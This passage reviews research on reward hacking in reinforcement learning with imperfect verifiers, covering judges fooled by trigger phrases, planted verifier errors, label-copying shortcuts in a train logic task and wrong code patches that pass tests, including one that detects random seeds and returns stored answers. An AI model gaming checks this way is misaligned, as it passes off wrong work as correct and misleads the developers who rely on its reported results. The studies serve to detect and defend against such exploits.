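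A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe. If half of all runs collapse, a developer who tries one has an even chance of seeing no problem. If three in ten collapse, three runs in a row will all succeed 34% of the time. Zhao and colleagues had one run that collapsed and one that didn't, and chance could explain the difference.

The same caution applies to the paper's test with a stronger policy. Three runs with Qwen2.5-7B against the same judge had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, so none reached the threshold. Li and colleagues conclude that the larger policy solves more problems and exploits the judge less. That is plausible, but if each run had a one-in-two chance of collapsing, all three would still stay below the threshold one time in eight.

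### Training with the hardened judge

The researchers repaired the judge by fine-tuning a small set of added parameters on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in casual wording, labelled YES. The other half, labelled NO, were discovered phrases alone, discovered phrases inside sentences that resemble the end of a solution, and ordinary wrong answers. The correct answers and ordinary wrong ones help train the judge to compare answers instead of just memorising phrases.

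They then repeated all 20 runs with the hardened judge.

| | MATH, original | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| True accuracy (%) | 15.4 | 19.0 | 6.2 | 12.8 |

The 94% drop in the mean on MATH is due in large part to one extreme run. The median, a better guide to a typical run, fell by 76%. The improvement is still very unlikely to be luck. If we pair each of the ten original runs with each of the ten hardened ones, the original run has more false positives in about 97 of the 100 pairs.

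With no collapses in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, since

$$(1 - 0.14)^{20} \approx 0.05$$

The accuracy figures are rough. The check counts a response as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in the text, so a wrong solution that mentions the right number passes. It also marks some correct answers in unusual notation as wrong, so a few of the remaining 42 false positives may actually be correct.

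Even with the hardened judge, two of the ten MATH runs ended with responses averaging under 30 words, and the policy in one GSM8K run ended up writing nothing. The judge had accepted only 68 wrong responses in that whole GSM8K run, which supports the suspicion that unstable training caused some of the empty outputs. Hardening removed most of the false reward, but it prevented all eight collapses only under the paper's definition of collapse.

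Most encouragingly, accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74. The search had not proposed an empty response, because every candidate contains at least one token. The judge therefore evidently learned something more general than a list of phrases, perhaps that a response without an answer is wrong.

### New phrases against hardened judges

Li and colleagues then repeated the search with a different random seed and found almost 4,000 new phrases. At least one of them fooled the hardened judges on 8.75% to 31% of problems, depending on the judge. The rate for the judge from the training runs was 10.25%, up from 0.42% in an earlier test with unfamiliar phrases. That test used about a ninth as many phrases, so some of the increase may come from having more phrases to try.

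This second search used the original models, so it shows only how the hardened judges handle unfamiliar phrases. The researchers also searched the hardened judges themselves, as an attacker could. None of 807 candidates fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B, and none of 50 fooled the hardened Omni-Judge. On a third hardened judge, 18 of 685 worked, mostly by inserting a fake reference answer. The Omni-Judge result, at least, is weak reassurance, because a search of that judge's own predictions had found no widely effective phrase before hardening either.

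The choice of fine-tuning phrases made a large difference for Omni-Judge. Before the fine-tuning, phrases found on Qwen and Gemma models fooled it on 30% of problems. The table shows how often the same phrases fooled it after fine-tuning on different selections of Llama-derived phrases.

| Training phrases | False positives on unfamiliar phrases (%) |
|---|---|
| The ten that had worked most often | 98.2 |
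| Ten spread over nine kinds of phrase | 4.0 |
| Fifty, mostly of two kinds | 99.9 |
| All 265, sampled equally often | 32.3 |
| All 265, with each kind equally often | 10.0 |

Every version rejected nearly all the phrases in the pool its training examples came from, so a developer who tested only on that pool would have missed the failures. The variety of the training phrases mattered more than their number, but each row comes from a single fine-tuning run, and a Qwen-based judge showed almost no difference between small and large selections. The hardened judge in the GRPO experiment didn't use balanced sampling, so the benefit of balanced sampling in training is unknown.

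### Whether repeated rounds would converge

Li and colleagues did not test the obvious next step, which is to search the repaired judge again, retrain it, and repeat until the search finds nothing. The closest evidence comes from research on chat model safety. *CHASE* (2026) alternates between training an attacking model and a defending chat model, and measures how well five attacks not used in training draw harmful answers from the defender. The attacks' mean score fell to 0.272 after one round, 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three.

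The reported percentages imply a starting score of about 0.48, so the three rounds lowered it by roughly 0.21, 0.11 and 0.05. *CHASE* describes these shrinking reductions as a sign of convergence. They may be, but the score could converge to a value above zero. If each further reduction were half the previous one, the score would level off near 0.07. Three rounds are too few to tell, and a judge that compares answers may behave differently from a chat model that refuses requests.

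The Omni-Judge results show that a round of retraining a judge can also make things much worse. Juneja and colleagues' proof of convergence for step graders relies on a doubtful assumption, so it doesn't settle whether retraining helps. If a search finds nothing, the judge may be robust, or the search may be proposing the wrong phrases.

### What one policy and one judge can establish

With ten seeds on each side and two datasets, the experiment gives good evidence that hardening reduced false positives for this policy and this judge. It can't show that other policy-judge pairs would behave the same way, and the paper's smaller experiments suggest they would not. The following results are for the 0.5B policy on MATH.

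| Judge | Problems on which some phrase worked | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 99% | none |
| Qwen3-30B | 99% | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen3-30B, hardened | 4% | 0 of 10 |
| General-Verifier | under 4% | 5 of 5 |

The somewhat different pools of phrases used for each judge hardly explain the first and last rows. Omni-Judge was highly vulnerable to phrases that imitate chat formatting, but the policy never wrote them. General-Verifier rejected nearly all the discovered phrases, yet every run against it collapsed, and about half of the responses were false positives. When a response broke off before the answer, this verifier supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then accepted the response. Huang and colleagues had trained a 7B policy against General-Verifier without any sign of hacking. The results may differ because a policy that often solves the problem has less to gain from unfinished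 responses.

The earlier *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found different weaknesses in each of the three reward models it searched, which had 27 to 340 billion parameters. Some phrases do carry over between related models. Li and colleagues report that phrases found on a 3B Llama model raised the scores that a 70B Llama-based reward model gave to bad responses. However, for several phrase lengths, their table lists more successful phrases than phrases tested, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

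## Planting known errors in a verifier

Li and colleagues' judges differed in size, training and prompt, so it is hard to tell which difference made one judge safe and another disastrous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with a verifier that makes no mistakes and adding known errors to it.

Their problems involve adding and subtracting decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program computes the exact answer, so the oracle reward is always right, whereas GPT-4o's judgments may not be. They trained two models that had not been instruction-tuned, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a close relative of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems, with four responses to each.

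Some of the added errors were random. The verifier accepted a fixed share of wrong responses or rejected a fixed share of correct ones, whatever the text looked like. The others were systematic, meaning they depended on some property of the response. For example, the verifier might accept any answer within 10% of the right one, or any response containing a certain word. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved on its first attempt.

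| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong responses | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct responses | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
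| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false negatives only delay learning. Their conclusion fits Qwen well but OLMo less well, because rejecting half of OLMo's correct responses left it 13.5 points lower at the end of training. A longer run might have closed the gap, but they didn't try one.

A policy can often learn to avoid systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify the responses.

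When the trigger word was "Certainly", the policy began its response with the word and then usually solved the problem properly. Accuracy levelled off because the verifier soon accepted nearly everything, which left no differences in reward to learn from. When the trigger word was "python", the policy instead wrote code and made up its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637.

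Even the plateau at 64.3% may overstate what Qwen learned. The untrained model already solved 53.3% of the problems when the researchers sampled its responses with less randomness, so part of the gain may come from more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other update rules and a 32B OLMo model, but not all of them held for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. That model never wrote "python", so the planted error had no effect. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, the other models had plateaued, but this model collapsed at most of the tolerances tested.

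### Which triggers cause a collapse

To explain why one word did so much more damage than the other, Egashira and colleagues measured how well the responses containing a trigger do under the correct verifier. They call this the trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^{*}$$

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of responses that contain trigger *t*, and *A<sub>i</sub>*\* is the advantage that response *i* would get from the correct verifier.

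Suppose a policy writes four responses to a problem and only the first two are correct. The four advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If "Certainly" appears in the first three responses, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33, and rewarding it would mostly reinforce correct responses. If "python" appears only in the last response, its conditional advantage is −1, and rewarding it would reinforce an incorrect one.

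The trigger's initial frequency also matters. Gupta and Joshi write that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two quantities. In this example, the product would be 0.33 × 75%, or +0.25, for "Certainly" and −1 × 25%, or −0.25, for "python". Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't multiply them, and their examples show why the product is a poor predictor. They trained separate policies with different three-word phrases as the trigger, including these four.

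| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

The product ranks "let me verify" near the bottom, but the run that rewarded it ended with the highest accuracy. Phrases that tend to accompany correct answers spread during training even if they are fairly rare at first, and accuracy then plateaus. A phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers usually disappears if it is rare and takes over if it is common. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions, which contain that phrase, instead of answering.

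The researchers chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses, so even a "rare" phrase appeared in about one response in twenty. Real exploits can start out far rarer, as the empty answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiments did. Calculating a conditional advantage also requires a correct verifier and a suspected trigger. A developer could use it to rank phrases from a search like Li and colleagues', but not to find a trigger that nobody has thought to look for.

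### Triggers that work only some of the time

The "python" trigger made training collapse when it worked every time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked 50% of the time, neither policy exploited the word, and training went almost as well as with the correct verifier.

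Gupta and Joshi attribute the last result to a conditional advantage that was too low. This can't be right, because conditional advantage depends only on the correct verifier's rewards and does not change with how often the planted error is triggered.

A more likely explanation is how much reward each approach can earn. A policy can write code in every response, but early in training it solves only about 20% of the problems, so an honest attempt earns about 0.2 on average. A trigger that always works earns 1, and honest attempts can never earn more than that. A trigger that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, which honest attempts exceed once the policy solves more than half of the problems. A trigger that works 80% of the time earns 0.8, which is close to what honest attempts can earn, since Qwen reached 85.6% with the correct verifier. This may be why its run went wrong before it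 recovered.

The verifier's initial error rate would not have predicted these outcomes. In another test, the researchers halved the range of the rule that accepts answers close to the right one, so that it accepted errors on only one side. The new rule accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided range probably taught the policies to overestimate or underestimate, because the right answer was no longer in the middle of the rewarded range.

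### Mixing in a correct verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tested a repair, replacing the faulty verifier with the correct one at regular intervals. With "Certainly" and with approximate answers, using the correct verifier on one step in ten was enough that training was mostly delayed instead of stuck at a plateau. With "python", the same schedule slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required the correct verifier on every other step.

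In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger anyway. It learned to combine the trigger with real solutions, so the faulty verifier accepted every response and all of them had an advantage of zero. Nearly all the learning then came from the steps that used the correct verifier, which made up 50 of the 500 steps when it was used one step in ten.

This is encouraging if a correct but expensive check exists, such as expert review. But a developer who can afford that check on half of all steps might do better to drop the faulty verifier and train on fewer problems.

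### How random errors scale the learning signal

The harmless-looking random errors in these experiments fit a simple theory. Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. A correct response then earns 1 − FNR on average, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns FPR, the false-positive rate. The difference between them is known as Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

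If a share *a* of the responses to a problem is correct, their average reward is FPR + *aJ*. Subtracting this group average, as GRPO does, gives

$$\text{correct: } (1-a)\,J \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -a\,J$$

With a perfect verifier these would be 1 − *a* and −*a*. The errors therefore multiply both by *J*, and the false-positive rate cancels out except for its effect on *J*. For a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a false-negative rate of 0.14,

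$$J = 1 - 0.10 - 0.14 = 0.76$$

If the policy succeeds in half of its attempts, a correct response averages +0.38 instead of +0.50, and a wrong one averages −0.38 instead of −0.50.

The errors also change the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. At a 50% success rate, this makes almost no difference. But on a problem the policy solves only 10% of the time, the signal falls to about 60% of its full strength, so the same verifier slows learning more on hard problems.

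Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a theory of a whole training run. In its simplest form, the share *p* of wrong responses to a problem changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ*(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, *p* shrinks towards zero however small *J* is. If *J* is zero, nothing changes on average, and if *J* is negative, wrong answers take over. The title refers to the prediction that errors with a positive *J* affect only the rate of learning and not its final outcome.

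They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with random errors in the verdicts and five runs per setting.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

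The change of direction around *J* = 0 is clear. The claim about the final outcome is still a prediction, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, while the noisy ones were still behind, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what would happen later. They also trained without a KL penalty. Their theory predicts that with one, accuracy settles at a level that depends on *J*, so extra training would not make up the whole difference.

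At *J* = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast the last errors disappear late in training, but their formula for that stage favours the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse. The early stage offers a better explanation. When only 12.8% of responses are correct, the formula gives a signal about 2.3 times as strong with the false negatives as with the false positives, because the false positives make the reward vary so much more. The true ratio is probably smaller, because so many false negatives would leave most problems with none of their eight responses accepted.

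The theory does not hold for triggers. In the "python" runs, the verifier accepted every correct response, so its false-negative rate was zero and *J* was 1 − FPR, which can never be negative. *J* started close to 1 and fell towards 0 as the word spread through the policy's responses. According to the theory, a policy should improve or at worst stay the same when *J* is not negative, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. The derivation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response, but with a trigger it is much more likely to accept the wrong responses that contain the trigger.

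### The case that imperfect verifiers suffice

Several studies report that training tolerates a lot of error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. For a random share *p* of the groups, they reversed every test result for every response. This turns each advantage into its exact opposite, so the average advantage is

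$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At *p* = 0.2, 60% of the signal remains, pointing in the right direction.

With no planted errors in the verifier, the policy's average score late in training was 0.890. It stayed within one point of that at every tested error rate up to 20%. The loss was about two points at 30% and substantial from 40%. The margin of error is wide. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

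Errors also seemed to do less harm when they affected whole groups of responses than when they affected individual responses. With 10% of the results reversed, the best score was 0.891 for whole-group errors and 0.864 for individual errors. Individual errors can rank a bad response above a good one in the same group, whereas reversing a whole group either keeps the ranking or inverts it. Most of these comparisons are based on one or two runs.

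Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the test results. Training with a 30B judge reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4B judge, the score peaked at only 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Their title therefore doesn't describe all of their results. They acknowledge that their random errors change each time the policy sees a problem, so they don't represent a verifier that keeps making the same mistakes. They also added no errors to the penalty for missing code blocks, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

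*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported even greater tolerance. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards and 4.8% before training. At 50%, where *J* is zero, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although *J* was still 0.4, so a positive *J* doesn't guarantee success even when the errors are unrelated to the text.

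In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking any answers, and accuracy peaked above 70%. Judges that rewarded similar reasoning openers ruined Zhao and colleagues' run, but here the phrases evidently encouraged the policy to reason. In the terms of the arithmetic experiments, they probably had a positive conditional advantage. The peak does not show where accuracy would have ended if training had continued.

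The choice of model may explain part of this robustness. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that models tolerate bad rewards better on tasks they are already good at. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The same model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, so it had probably seen many of them before. If a model improves with random rewards, its improvement with noisy rewards is weak evidence that the noise was harmless.

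### Wrong reference answers

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had written, rather than reversing rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an average drop across five mathematics benchmarks of 1.5 points with 10% of the answers replaced and 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The researchers had to recheck their labels because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct.

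Storing a wrong reference answer differs from reversing the rewards because it rewards a particular mistake. Suppose the stored answer to the problem about Jeff's walk is 15 instead of 30. The verifier then accepts only 15, which rewards the policy for leaving out Jeff's walk home. Reversing the rewards would make the verifier accept every answer except 30, which wouldn't favor any particular mistake. Since the wrong labels come from the model's own attempts, they are mistakes it is likely to make again.

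But the policy can't turn this into a general exploit, because the accepted answer differs for each problem. That may be why accuracy fell by less than ten points even with every label wrong, whereas a single trigger word lowered Qwen's accuracy by 85 points. "Destructive" seems too strong a word for the smaller drop. Zhu and Kang also found that policies trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. The wrong labels may not explain all of that decline, since in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, even training with a perfect verifier lowered the share of problems that Qwen solved in 16 attempts from 93.8% to 91.0%.

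The difference between these errors also affects which corrections work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) corrects random errors by adjusting the reward *r*:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

The denominator is *J*. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. The average reward is then exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. Policies trained with the correction performed nearly as well as those trained on clean rewards. A related correction that uses only the false-negative rate failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, even when they supplied the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive.

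The main results can be set side by side. The values of *J* follow from how each study introduced its errors.

| Study | Error | *J* at the start | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Reversed rewards for 20% of groups | 0.6 | under 1 |
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen | Random 50% of wrong responses accepted | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen | Reversed rewards for 40% of questions | 0.2 | 3.8 |
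| Zhu and Kang | Every reference answer wrong | below 0 | 9.8 |
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen | Every response with "python" accepted | close to 1 | 85.0 |

The tasks and models differ too much for a close comparison, but the verifier with the best initial *J* produced by far the worst policy. The findings of the optimistic and pessimistic studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

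### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi find much the same pattern throughout their survey. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger do limited or gradual damage. The damage was limited in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), for example, where leaky unit tests raised the training reward but wrong programs did not spread.

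The central claim is partly true by definition. The survey calls a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and researchers usually have to run the training to find out whether it can. Developers can use the claim to decide what to look for, but not to predict which flaw in a new verifier will be exploitable. Gupta and Joshi themselves list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors as the largest gap in the field.

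Random errors can also do substantial harm. In one study, flipping rewards independently at random lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and left out GRPO's clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about six points in a short test.

They also report an open disagreement over whether developers should favour verifiers with few false positives or simply maximise *J*, and name Plesner and colleagues as supporters of the first view. The revised version of Plesner and colleagues' paper no longer supports that view. In it, they state that their experiments can't separate the effects of the two error rates, because swapping the rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged. Rad and colleagues warn that false positives are especially dangerous, which fits their results at *J* = 0.3.

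Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The seven include tests of the mixed-in correct verifier, Li and colleagues' hardened judge and Agrawal and colleagues' VeriGate, as well as Huang and colleagues' comparison of verifiers. Zhao and colleagues' Master-RM isn't among them because it was tested only on fixed responses. The survey found no defence shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

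The evidence also covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers measure a verifier's false positives and false negatives separately on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training. These rates can change during training as sharply as they did in the "python" runs.

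## Wrong programs, shortcut rules and faulty proofs that pass automatic checks

A verifier that only runs code can still accept wrong responses if it checks less than the task asks for, even though it contains no language model that a stray bracket could confuse. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found such a loophole in a logic task. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, lists which trains go east and which go west, and asks for the simplest rule that separates them.

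The verifier applies the submitted rule to the trains in the problem and accepts the rule if it picks out every eastbound train and no westbound one. It doesn't compare the response with a stored rule, since a correct rule can take many forms. Suppose a problem has these three trains.

| Train | Its car | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0, red and short | east |
| train1 | car1, blue and short | west |
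| train2 | car2, red and long | east |

The intended rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car, but the verifier also accepts "train0 is eastbound, train2 is eastbound", which only copies the labels from the question.

Helff and colleagues close this loophole with a second check. They rename every train and car, keep the colours and other attributes the same, and apply the same response to the renamed problem. They call this isomorphic verification because the two problems have the same logical structure.

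| Response | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| East if it has a red car | accepts | accepts |
| train0 and train2 are eastbound | accepts | rejects |
| East if it has car0 or car2 | accepts | rejects |
| East if it has a short car | rejects | rejects |
| East if it has a short red car or a long red car | accepts | accepts |

The third response is a list written as a rule, and GPT-5 produced one much like it. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asks for a rule, and this is the easiest way to write a list as one.

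Renaming can't catch the last response in the table because it names no train. The response still only describes the eastbound trains one by one, and its rule would miss a red car of medium length. Catching this would require testing the rule on trains that the problem didn't include.

### Which models listed the labels

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 problems of increasing difficulty, with one attempt at each. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed with the original names but failed with the new ones.

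| Model | Shortcuts, easier half | Shortcuts, harder half | Hardest quarter solved with a valid rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest problems. It also produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study, so the overall trends mostly reflect this one model's behavior.

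Of the hardest problems that each model failed to solve properly, nano took the shortcut on about 76%, GPT-5 on under 1%, and mini on 42% at high effort, which lets it write more text before answering. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the differences. At low effort, mini took no shortcuts, though it solved few hard problems.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. None of their eight comparison models took one, but neither did the 32B and 7B versions of OLMo-3, which both had such training. They also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Three of the comparison models wrote valid logic programs only about half the time, which left them fewer chances to pass either check. The two 32B OLMo models make a better comparison, because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and took 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3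 took none.

The most direct evidence comes from two training runs by Helff and colleagues. They trained two copies of a 7B OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the renamed problems. They computed both scores throughout, so the isomorphic score served as an oracle reward. In the run with the original verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the final gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. If each response earns either 10 points or nothing, roughly a third of the responses by then were lists that the verifier accepted.

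With the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed near zero, so the policy didn't learn to use names. The fix takes almost no compute to run. The policy's rules may still fail on new trains, because both verifiers accept a rule that describes the eastbound trains one by one.

### Answers that are off by one

Rule-based verifiers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often over details as trivial as a final full stop. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) also tests whether these verifiers accept wrong answers. A program changes each reference answer in a way that guarantees it is wrong, such as adding 1, and submits the result to the verifier, so the test needs no human judgment.

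Three of the four verifiers rejected every off-by-one answer. The fourth gave the following results.

| Reference answer | Off-by-one answers tested | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | 1,081 | 0% |
| 10,000 or more | 206 | 100% |

This verifier first compares the two answers as text, then as numbers, and finally with algebra software. The numerical comparison allows a relative error of 10<sup>−4</sup>, so it accepts an answer *x* for a reference *a* if

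$$|x - a| \le 10^{-4}\,|a|$$

When an answer is off by one, the left side is 1 and the condition becomes |*a*| ≥ 10,000, which explains the threshold exactly. For a reference of 1,000,000, the same rule accepts any answer within 100 of it.

Such a tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals but not for exact counts, where off-by-one errors are common. Comparing whole numbers exactly would fix this. The verifier's overall false-positive rate of 16% for off-by-one answers is not very informative, because it depends entirely on how many large numbers the test contains. The rate would have been zero on AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999.

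Xin did not train a policy against this verifier. An exploit seems unlikely to spread far, because the policy would still have to come within 0.01% of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues planted a tolerance of 10%, a thousand times wider, which held their policies on a plateau.

Xin also found that the same verifier crashed or otherwise gave no verdict on about an eighth of the correct answers. If software records a crash as a rejection, the verifier can look strict on answers it never checked. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) extends this kind of testing to code verifiers. These can reward a wrong program if they run only the tests that the policy can see, or if they treat printed output as evidence that the program works.

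### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Tests for real software are harder to write than a numerical comparison. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug reports from Python projects. For each one, a model has to write a patch, which is a change to the project's code, and the patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. The developers' own fix serves as the reference patch.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. A passing patch counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the reference patch when both ran on the same inputs. This check was necessary because the attacking model sometimes returned the correct fix. It reduced the number of tasks counted as exploitable from 14 of 49 (28.6%) to 11 (22.4%). Gupta and Joshi cite a rate of 28.5%, which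 the revised version of Rajan's paper no longer supports.

The result depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. The figures below are percentages of the 49 tasks.

| Attacking model | Some passing patch behaves differently | It differs on a case from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference patch | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference patch | 57.8 | 21.8 |
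| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0 | 10.2 |

The last row is closest to training, because a policy doesn't have access to the reference patch during training. The right-hand column is safer to rely on, since a patch can differ from the reference on an unrelated input and still be a valid fix. The figure in that row and column is about one task in ten, from a small sample that covers only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

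The attacker was told to cheat, so these rates describe what the tests allow, not what an ordinary policy does. Rajan therefore also examined the patches that the developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model, had kept for fine-tuning because they passed the tests. Of 873 patches that Rajan ran alongside the reference, 19.4% gave a different result on a case from the bug report. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and the rate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined its verdicts with a second model's. No person checked these verdicts.

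Some wrong fixes go well beyond careless programming. One skips the exact path that the test examines, and another detects the tests' random seeds and returns answers from a stored table. In a more recent training set from NVIDIA, the same method found wrong fixes in 2.3% of patches, though the checks were less thorough.

Estimates for public leaderboards vary even more. Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) on the DeepSWE benchmark were wrong, and cites another audit that rejected 43.5% of passing attempts there. The two audits covered different models and used different standards of proof. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so 0.9% is a minimum.

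### Why leaky tests did little damage in training

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measures what happens when a policy trains on tests that accept wrong programs. The tasks were short Python problems from MBPP, which has about three tests per task. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks, for 400 steps per run. Five runs used the original tests for reward, and five used the extra ones.

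The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward. On new tasks, scored with the extra tests, the policies trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points worse, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. It also didn't grow when training continued to 800 steps.

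The GRPO update helps to explain this. Suppose four of eight programs are correct, two are wrong but pass the tests, and two fail. The six that pass each get an advantage of +0.58, and the two that fail each get −1.73. The update reinforces wrong programs that pass as strongly as correct ones, so it doesn't push the model to replace correct programs with wrong ones.

The update favours only wrong programs when every accepted program in a group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with any accepted program. Even then, what the update taught the model was specific to one task. On the task with the most wrong programs, the 55 that the audit confirmed as wrong were all different, and the study found no common trick in the rest. The untrained model had already produced most of the same wrong outputs.

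Listing labels affects training differently from these errors. A list passes on every train problem and takes no reasoning, so on hard problems it earns more reward than an honest attempt. A wrong program that happens to pass three tests usually results from an honest attempt, and the policy has no general method for producing another one on the next task.

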